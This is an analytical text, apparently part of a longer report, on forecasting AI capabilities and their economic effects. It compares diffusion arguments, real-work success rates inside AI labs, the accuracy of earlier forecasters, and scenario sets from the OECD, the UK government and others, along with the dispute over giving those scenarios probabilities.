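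The AI Futures dates can also be tested early. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the autumn of 2027, the version of the main model that gave February will look doubtful, although missing a median date does not refute a forecast. A deliberate slowdown would complicate the test, because the forecasts assume there will not be one. Outsiders may also learn the result late, since Anthropic's most capable models were unreleased when METR measured the acceleration.

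## From what systems can do to what changes in the world

Forecasting when AI can do month-long software tasks is not enough to forecast its impact on output, jobs or prices. If a system passes a test of such tasks in 2028, a software firm may see large effects that year or almost none. The effect depends on how much checking the firm's work needs, how many of its jobs resemble the test and how quickly its staff change their habits, none of which the test measures.

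### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case for slow impact in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

They divide the process into stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, and *innovation* turns the methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision by one person, team or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to firms, laws and norms. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example for each of four stages. The last column of the table summarises the limits on speed the essay describes.

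| Stage | Narayanan's example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Products | An AI code editor | A product has to work reliably, and much of the knowledge it needs is unwritten |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn where a product helps and where it is risky |
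| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Slow adoption also makes products improve more slowly, because developers learn from how people use them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

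Electricity is their main historical example. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, and they then had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. The IMF (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

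For safety-critical fields, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on their earlier review of about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal risk. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques. The failure of a newer kind of system helps explain why institutions are cautious. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help warn the doctor.

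The electricity example is convincing evidence that large gains require reorganisation, but weaker evidence of how long it takes, since a software company has no factory to rebuild. The sepsis tool is a better guide to hospitals than to software firms, where a failed program usually does less damage and programmers can often test it before anyone uses it.

### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

AI reaches users through computers and phones that they already own. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, suggests that AI might also adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure the job. For instance, a capable agent could read a firm's old files and convert them to a new format. Competition could also speed up adoption if nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries use AI early and outcompete more cautious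 rivals.

Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most people used generative AI rarely. In August 2024 it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later reply to critics, also dismisses the famous figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months, because two months is long enough for curious people to try a product but not to change how they work. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

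*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that the personal computer is a worse comparison for AI than social media, search and smartphones, which all took off within years. It adds that surveys of adults leave out companies' automated use of AI and probably miss the heaviest individual users. The complaint about surveys is fair, and casual use alone cannot easily explain the rapid growth of AI developers' revenue.

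More recent surveys of firms show steady growth in AI use. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both cited US Census Bureau survey figures in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the log-odds keep rising at that rate, half of US firms will use AI a little over three years after the 22% reading, and nine-tenths after about nine years. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Use is therefore spreading over years rather than decades, but the share of McKinsey's respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

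Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI could not remove the remaining obstacles, because many of them lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it, because many organisations would have to act together to replace it. This argument is strong for aviation and medicine but weaker for software, where a single team can often change its methods without asking a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

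### Predictions that critics say have failed

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have already disproved some of the essay's claims about building products. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that general methods plus more computing power had never come close to replacing specialised work in product development. Their example was social media recommendation systems, which still needed about a million lines of hand-written code. The critique replies that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code.

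This is a good objection, since writing code was a large part of the work of turning a model into a product. But the essay made a stronger claim about applications that are hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. Faster programming does not shorten the real-world testing these applications need, such as hospital trials.

The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The critique also says that both of these predictions are already false or soon will be.

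Narayanan and Kapoor had already defended the forecasting prediction against Scott Alexander, who argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. They replied that they are comparing AI with trained people who use tools, and who can improve as data and training improve. Enormous amounts of computation give AI a decisive advantage in chess, but computation helps much less in forecasting, so a good team with simple tools can come close to the highest possible accuracy.

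The 2026 critique answers that comparing AI with "people plus AI" makes the claim almost true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. It cites chess, where Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together beat the strongest computer alone, although the human had added nothing since about 2013. This objection applies less to the forecasting prediction, because it specifies *simple* tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they have not settled how much to allow for minor human failings such as overconfidence, so both sides could claim to be right if AI wins narrowly. The persuasion prediction is also hard to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that persuading people to donate to charity counts when people often donate willingly.

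None of this settles how fast AI will spread. The critique says that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion" and are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects mainly to the word "normal", because a change can be slow and still be unprecedented.

### More code, fewer extra products

Software development is the best place to look for early effects, since AI is good at it and developers leave records of their work. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests the developers authored had reached 2.09 times its baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and counting pull requests doesn't measure how large or useful the changes are.

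Demirer, Musolff and Yang also measured what happened after the code was written. Their September 2026 study found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study.

Faster coding can have this effect even if all the new code is good. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast (180% more) and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30% when coding makes up about 36% of the work:

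1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 1.30

Design, testing, review and decisions about what to build could easily account for the other 64%. The calculation is only an illustration, since "up to 180%" is the largest effect and the 30% may describe different developers. But the pattern fits the theory of diffusion, which predicts that speeding up one step brings a modest gain unless people reorganise the rest of the process.

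### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that develop AI should face the fewest obstacles to using it, since they have the newest models and expert users. Naam argued in November 2026 that these companies' own data show much weaker performance than benchmarks imply. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark scores imply the same success rate on tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend in METR's results would predict. Google has published data for only one period, so its trend cannot be calculated.

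OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives agents' success rates on research tasks in two ranges of length, which allows a rough check. If the middle of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) stands for the whole range, METR's curve passes through both points and gives the horizons in the last two rows.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
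| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's, though partly by luck, because he adjusted his figure upwards for ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks and faulty tools. His claim about slow growth also holds for the 80% horizon. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon is also less reliable. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 or 10 minutes respectively, while the 50% horizon would stay close to two hours. The data are therefore strong evidence of a large gap between tests and real work, but weak evidence that progress on real work is slow.

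Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, not specialists in the field. Specialists can be up to ten times faster, which could account for as many as 3.3 of the five doublings in the 33-fold gap. The rest probably reflects the messiness of real work. Some tasks fail regardless of length because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks, which makes an 80% success rate very hard to reach.

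The measurements also have weaknesses. In its September post under the same title, OpenAI says that an AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and that its charts of success rates leave out cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The figures would overstate progress if researchers had learned to delegate easier tasks, and understate it if they had begun delegating harder ones.

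Benchmarks had shown a similar mismatch earlier, when the best 50% horizon was about an hour. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why AI had not taken over the many real tasks that take less than an hour, such as writing emails. One answer is that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. The essay reports that on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%. Systems have improved since, but a long horizon on one kind of task still does not guarantee even a short one on another.

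Agents with a short 80% horizon can still help people a lot, even if they often fail, provided the failures are easy to spot. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. If their answers are accurate, 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells these agents, so 1.7 may be too high.

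### Estimating the gap

To turn a capability forecast into an impact forecast, a forecaster needs four quantities: how reliably AI does the work, how much it costs to specify and check, what share of all work it covers, and how soon organisations change. The first two give the time saved on a task. If a person redoes every failed task from the beginning:

net saving = success rate − (time to specify and check ÷ time to do the task)

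At OpenAI's 35% success rate for four- to eight-hour tasks, delegation saves time only if specifying and checking the work take less than 35% of the time the task would take a person. This limit varies widely by type of work, because OpenAI's agents succeed in 79% of cases when they monitor training runs but in only 25% when they write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people need substantial effort to correct. The calculation leaves out undetected mistakes, so the success rate has to be much higher where those are dangerous.

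Checking an AI's work takes little effort if an automatic test can show whether the result is correct. According to a blog review of METR's research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the most important question about giving AI a month-long task is whether such a test exists. Without one, someone has to read and understand a month's worth of work.

The third quantity, the share of work covered, limits the total gain:

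output per person = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work covered × net saving)

If AI covers 40% of the work, even a perfect system that needs no checking raises output by only 67%. OpenAI similarly expects that in its own research, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. The share of work AI covers may grow as firms redesign jobs around it, as factory owners eventually did with electricity.

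The delay before organisations change is the hardest of the four to estimate, but the adoption surveys give a rough guide. If 30% of teams have reorganised their work in the year a new ability appears, the share reaches 50% after about 18 months at the pace McKinsey reports for large companies, or a little over two years at the pace in the Census figures. Both surveys count firms that use AI, which is easier than reorganising around it, so the real delays are probably longer.

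### What a firm would see in the year of the month-long task

Suppose METR finds in 2028 that a system completes month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. If real work is still 33 times harder than the test, as Naam's figure for OpenAI implies, the system will be 80% reliable on real tasks that take an expert about five hours. If the gap has narrowed to tenfold, it will be that reliable on tasks that take an expert about two working days. A manager could delegate a bug fix or a small feature and expect the system to succeed four times in five, but would need to divide a month-long project into parts and supervise the work.

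The table estimates AI's effect on a software firm in 2028. Each estimate assumes the same test result and 80% success on the jobs the firm delegates to AI. The other inputs are illustrative. The gains are relative to a firm that uses no AI, so some of them will have occurred before 2028.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying and checking, as a share of task time | 40% | 20% | 10% |
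| Net saving on each delegated task | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Share of developers' work covered | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Output of a team that has reorganised | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.96 times |
| Teams that have reorganised | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Extra output across the firm | 2% | 9% | 58% |

In the middle case the firm gets about 9% more software from the same staff, which could be hard to distinguish from normal variation between years. In the fast case its best teams produce almost twice as much, and managers have to decide whether to build more or employ fewer people. The effect on the firm differs nearly thirtyfold between the slow and fast cases, so even a perfect forecast of the test result would leave most of the uncertainty about the effect that year.

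Young software companies with good automatic tests are the most likely to be near the fast case, while banks and hospitals with old systems are more likely to be near the slow one. Price will also matter. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, more than most firms pay a programmer. Unlike OpenAI, other firms pay those prices, and until prices fall they will have reason to run the longest agent tasks only for their most valuable work.

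## Correcting a forecast by the record of earlier ones

Trends, causal models and adoption surveys can all mislead a forecaster in ways that are hard to see at the time. One safeguard is to check how earlier forecasts made in the same way turned out. If most of them predicted dates that were too late, the new forecast should probably move earlier. If they missed in both directions, its date can stay the same but its range should widen.

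To compare errors on different quantities, we can divide the growth that happened by the growth the forecaster expected:

pace = actual growth ÷ expected growth

Growth here means the change in log-odds for test scores, and the number of doublings for time horizons and revenue. A pace of 2 means progress was twice as fast as forecast. To correct a new forecast, the forecaster divides the remaining time by the pace typical of earlier forecasts.

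### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The institute regularly questions experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 339 experts. One early question was about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 19% when the panel began answering in the summer of 2025.

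| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 41% |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
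| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | About $105 billion in July 2026 |

The first miss was modest. Progress on FrontierMath in 2025 was 1.65 times as fast as the median expert expected, but the result was just inside the range that a typical expert gave a 50% chance (23% to 41%). The miss in 2026 was much larger. A typical expert had given only a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed 93% more than four years before that date.

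The 94% score and the revenue forecast come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a member of the panel, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, and concluded that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated AI progress. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) supports the revenue outcome, putting OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion and citing reports of $65 billion for Anthropic.

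Some of Todd's other figures do not match the original surveys. He says he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the panel made forecasts for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. He also calls himself more optimistic than most, which fits the 2025 question, where the median expert forecast was 31%. If 2025 is the right year, he missed by 9 percentage points, much less than he implies.

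Todd reports a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports 33%. The hard set had only 15 problems, so the two figures differ by three problems. Both scores are well above the experts' forecast of 14%, which is about two problems.

Todd also says that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but superforecasters underestimated time horizons less than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached about eight hours in September 2026, although that figure is a rough estimate, not a METR measurement.

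Superforecasters did worse in an older tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 settled questions from that tournament, in which 169 people forecast developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and other fields in 2022. On four questions about AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

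### A survey that was mostly right

Another group did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who forecast the year's results around its start. Most learned of the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, the site that ran it. The last column of the table applies the pace formula to their median forecasts. (RE-Bench scores are not percentages, so its pace uses the plain difference in scores.)

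| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.48 |
| Cybench, computer security tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.93 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.37 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
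| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.52 |

The median pace on the five benchmarks is 1.06, so these forecasts were almost right on average, though some individual errors were large. The FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still submitting forecasts, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

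These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But this belief alone does not explain their accuracy, because those who expected such machines at a later date predicted the benchmark results slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Two explanations for slow forecasts

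Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to expect equal gains in percentage points, although on a logarithmic scale going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as 10% to 20%.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts fit the first explanation well. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months (1.18 doublings in 255 days). That is METR's trend since 2019, but the leading models had been improving faster than that for two years. At the newer rate of one doubling every 4.2 months, the horizon would reach six hours by year-end, as Todd predicted.

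The experts' date for eight-hour tasks is harder to explain. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 3.4 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Many of them must have expected a sharp slowdown or had harder tasks than METR's in mind.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. If a forecaster today already uses the newer trend and a logarithmic scale, shifting the forecast date because earlier forecasters used neither would correct the same mistakes twice.

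### Scenarios, compute models and public claims

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas the panels had underestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario, which they had helped write, with events. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd gives 70% to 90%, citing the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

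The average hides large differences. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario predicted revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company, far below Anthropic's actual annualised revenue of around $65 billion.

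*AI 2027* has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

Compute-based forecasts have a shorter record. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that her main assumptions were right but her date was about twenty years too late. That judgment is based on newer forecasts, since there is no agreement yet that human-level AI exists. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that the field lacks settled forecasts to check its methods against.

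They also report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and it has since moved another five years earlier. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters adjust too slowly, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. This is weaker evidence than comparing forecasts with what actually happened.

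Confident public predictions have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four of them as missed. The misses included Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which probably makes misses more likely. AI was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's own code by November 2026, about a year late. That fits Todd's rule of thumb that things AI leaders expect in six months take six to eighteen.

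The oldest record, of predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, is worse. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined such predictions going back decades and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier ones that had already failed. These predictions mostly weren't based on measured trends, so their record is more useful for judging today's predicted dates for general human-level AI than for judging forecasts about software tasks.

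### Forecasts of little change in GDP and jobs

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has not been one. They seem to have underestimated AI more on quantities closer to the technology itself. Their forecasts were far too low for mathematics scores and too low by about half for revenue in 2025. They were closer on use at work, where most expected AI to assist with 4% of tasks by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%. Slow diffusion would produce this pattern.

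However, a forecast of little change over eighteen months is easy to get right. The 2022 tournament included another simple rule, that nothing would change, and individual forecasters did not beat it either. This was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. A forecaster who predicts an ordinary year for the economy will usually be right, even if a large change is coming.

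AI companies' revenue is also still too small to have much effect on national statistics. The $105 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic equals about a third of 1% of annual US output. If it tripled two more times, it would equal about 3%, which economists could hardly miss. The record therefore supports leaving near-term economic forecasts unchanged for a year or so, but it gives little reason to forecast little change in 2030.

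### How far to trust the record

The questions are few, and their answers depend on the same events. A better training method can raise scores on mathematics, programming and computer use within months, so four underestimates may reflect a single surprise. People also tend to choose benchmarks on which AI has begun to improve but still has room to rise. Tests on which every model scores zero seldom appear in these surveys, which makes steady progress look more typical than it is.

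Many of the graders are scoring their own forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions would have made their figure for 2025 75% (or 84% using the median). For METR's 80% horizon, the pace is 1.04 relative to the curve they intended to publish and 0.66 relative to the curve they published by mistake. They disclose all of this and chose the less flattering average, which makes deliberate bias unlikely, but a reader can still get quite different corrections from the same predictions.

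Forecasters are sometimes too optimistic about technology. In the 2022 tournament, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

A forecast that follows a run of underestimates will not necessarily be low, because people learn from their misses and sometimes overreact, as they did after o3. Todd's latest revenue forecast, $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026, may be too high.

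### The correction for the month-long task

The middle forecast for the month-long task was 24 months from May 2026. The table shows how much the corrected forecast depends on the choice of record.

| Record used | Pace | Month-long task |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | May 2028 |
| 2025 survey, median of five benchmarks | 1.06 | End of March 2028 |
| Expert panel on FrontierMath in 2025 | 1.65 | July 2027 |
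| *AI 2027*, as graded in July 2026 | 0.75 | January 2029 |

The 2025 survey is the best match because its benchmark questions were also about measured scores and many of its respondents extended recent trends. The panel's experts seem to have expected slower growth than the recent trend, and *AI 2027* assumed faster growth, so neither error should carry over to a plain extension of the trend. The shift should therefore be about six weeks at most. Because that figure rests on only five related results, a forecaster might reasonably apply half of it and move the date three weeks earlier, to late April 2028.

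The range matters more. The survey's slowest and fastest benchmark results, 0.48 and 1.93, correspond to July 2030 and May 2027. If the errors were independent and of the same kind, a sixth result would fall between the lowest and highest of the first five two times in three:

(5 − 1) ÷ (5 + 1) = 67%

A span of more than three years is thus only a 67% range, and even that is too confident because the errors are related. The respondents' own 80% ranges were reasonable for benchmarks, where they contained the outcome between 70% and 87% of the time. For revenue they contained it only 58% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 80%, assuming normally distributed errors. A forecaster who also predicts money or use should widen the range accordingly.

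Meeting the end-of-2028 deadline requires a pace of at least 0.76, which four of the five benchmarks exceeded. With so few cases, forecasters commonly add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives five out of seven, or 71%. This is a starting probability that a system will have the required ability by the deadline. A forecaster who expects compute to slow in 2028, or who doubts that METR will have enough month-long tasks to measure such a system, should use a lower probability.

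## Building a set of scenarios and giving them probabilities

The forecast for the month-long software task now has a central date in spring 2028, a range of about three years and a starting probability of 71%. A single probability doesn't show how the forecast could fail. AI might miss the deadline because chips run short, or a system might meet it without anyone being able to measure the result. Both outcomes would count as a no for the forecast, but a set of scenarios keeps them separate because they call for very different plans.

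To build a set of scenarios, forecasters list what they don't know and keep the two or three uncertainties that change the result most. They combine the possible outcomes of these uncertainties, drop combinations that contradict themselves, and describe each remaining case with numbers. They then give each case a probability and name the observations that would change it. Most published sets of AI scenarios leave out the probabilities.

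### Combining the uncertainties

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains this process in the most detail. For the first edition, which it began in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It defined two plausible extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other removed the incoherent combinations and left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

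The June 2026 edition adds the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty and groups its five scenarios by speed of progress. AI progress slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one. The scenarios assume no action by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies and test them in each one. But the experts chose the original five for variety, so the number of scenarios in a group doesn't indicate how likely that group is.

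A set of scenarios is easier to follow when it is built from fewer uncertainties. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, builds five scenarios mainly from two questions: whether AI research automates itself quickly, and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. CFG modelled its method partly on Shell's energy scenarios and the climate pathways of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Each scenario has two endings, to help policymakers think about different responses.

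CFG's scenarios are harder to use for forecasting. The "Plateau" scenario has two endings. In one, a huge last training run disappoints, and in the other it produces far more reliable agents. A probability for "Plateau" would therefore cover both a continued plateau and renewed progress. For their probabilities to add up to 100%, scenarios need to exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

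### Putting numbers on each case

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios in February 2026: AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) based the scenarios on published research, interviews with nine experts and a review by a larger expert group. They consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities.

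Each scenario has a rule for how the time horizon grows, so the set can be checked. The table applies these rules to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, assuming the first doubling takes seven months. The third column shows when each scenario reaches 3.1 hours, the 80% horizon that METR charted for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| OECD scenario | Rule | Reaches 3.1 hours | Reaches a working month (167 hours) |
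|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The horizon doubles once, then stops | Never | Never |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | October 2027 | 2042 |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | April 2027 | August 2030 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | February 2027 | January 2029 |

METR's measurement came nine months earlier than even the fastest scenario predicted. None of the four scenarios reaches the month-long task by the end of 2028, so someone who relied on them would have answered no in every case. They were too slow mainly because they start from METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, although models had been improving faster since 2024.

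Hobbs and colleagues call the lines illustrative and the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that their accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, but in 2034 if it took 3% less. A forecaster can still use the rules by restarting them from the latest measurement and doubling time. The scenarios describe nine kinds of ability, including social interaction and robotics, so a government can use them to consider which public services would change first.

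The OECD says that *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which combines stalling and slowing into one of its three paths. The two publications are not independent evidence that every path is plausible. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Safety Report, was one of the nine experts, and the report's writing team advised the OECD.

### The dispute over probabilities

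The main argument for publishing scenarios without probabilities is that nobody knows enough to estimate the probabilities. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out of the scope of its scenarios and says that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. A department can test whether a policy would survive a sudden rise in unemployment without knowing how likely the rise is.

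However, readers may treat unweighted scenarios as equally likely. Equal weights depend on how each set divides up the possibilities, so they aren't neutral. The table shows what equal weights would imply for three sets, and compares the results with the probabilities that *Preparing for the Age of AI*, from the German appliedAI Institute, assigns to its three cases.

| Set | Progress stalls or slows | Continues | Accelerates |
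|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, four scenarios | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| *International AI Safety Report*, three paths | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| UK government, five scenarios | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| appliedAI Institute, stated probabilities | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The categories do not match exactly. In the UK's slowest scenarios, for instance, AI still becomes substantially more capable than it is today. But with equal weights, splitting one case into two makes it more likely, even though the split should not affect its probability.

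Hobbs and colleagues also had some evidence about how likely the scenarios were, which the four headings don't show. Their experts' expectations for 2030 matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, although the experts considered a much wider range plausible.

#### The precedent in climate research

Climate researchers have argued for decades about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published a set of scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in a 2001 article, *What is "dangerous" climate change?* He argued that policy analysts need probabilities to judge how serious the danger is, and that if the experts who build the scenarios do not provide them, users who know less will have to guess.

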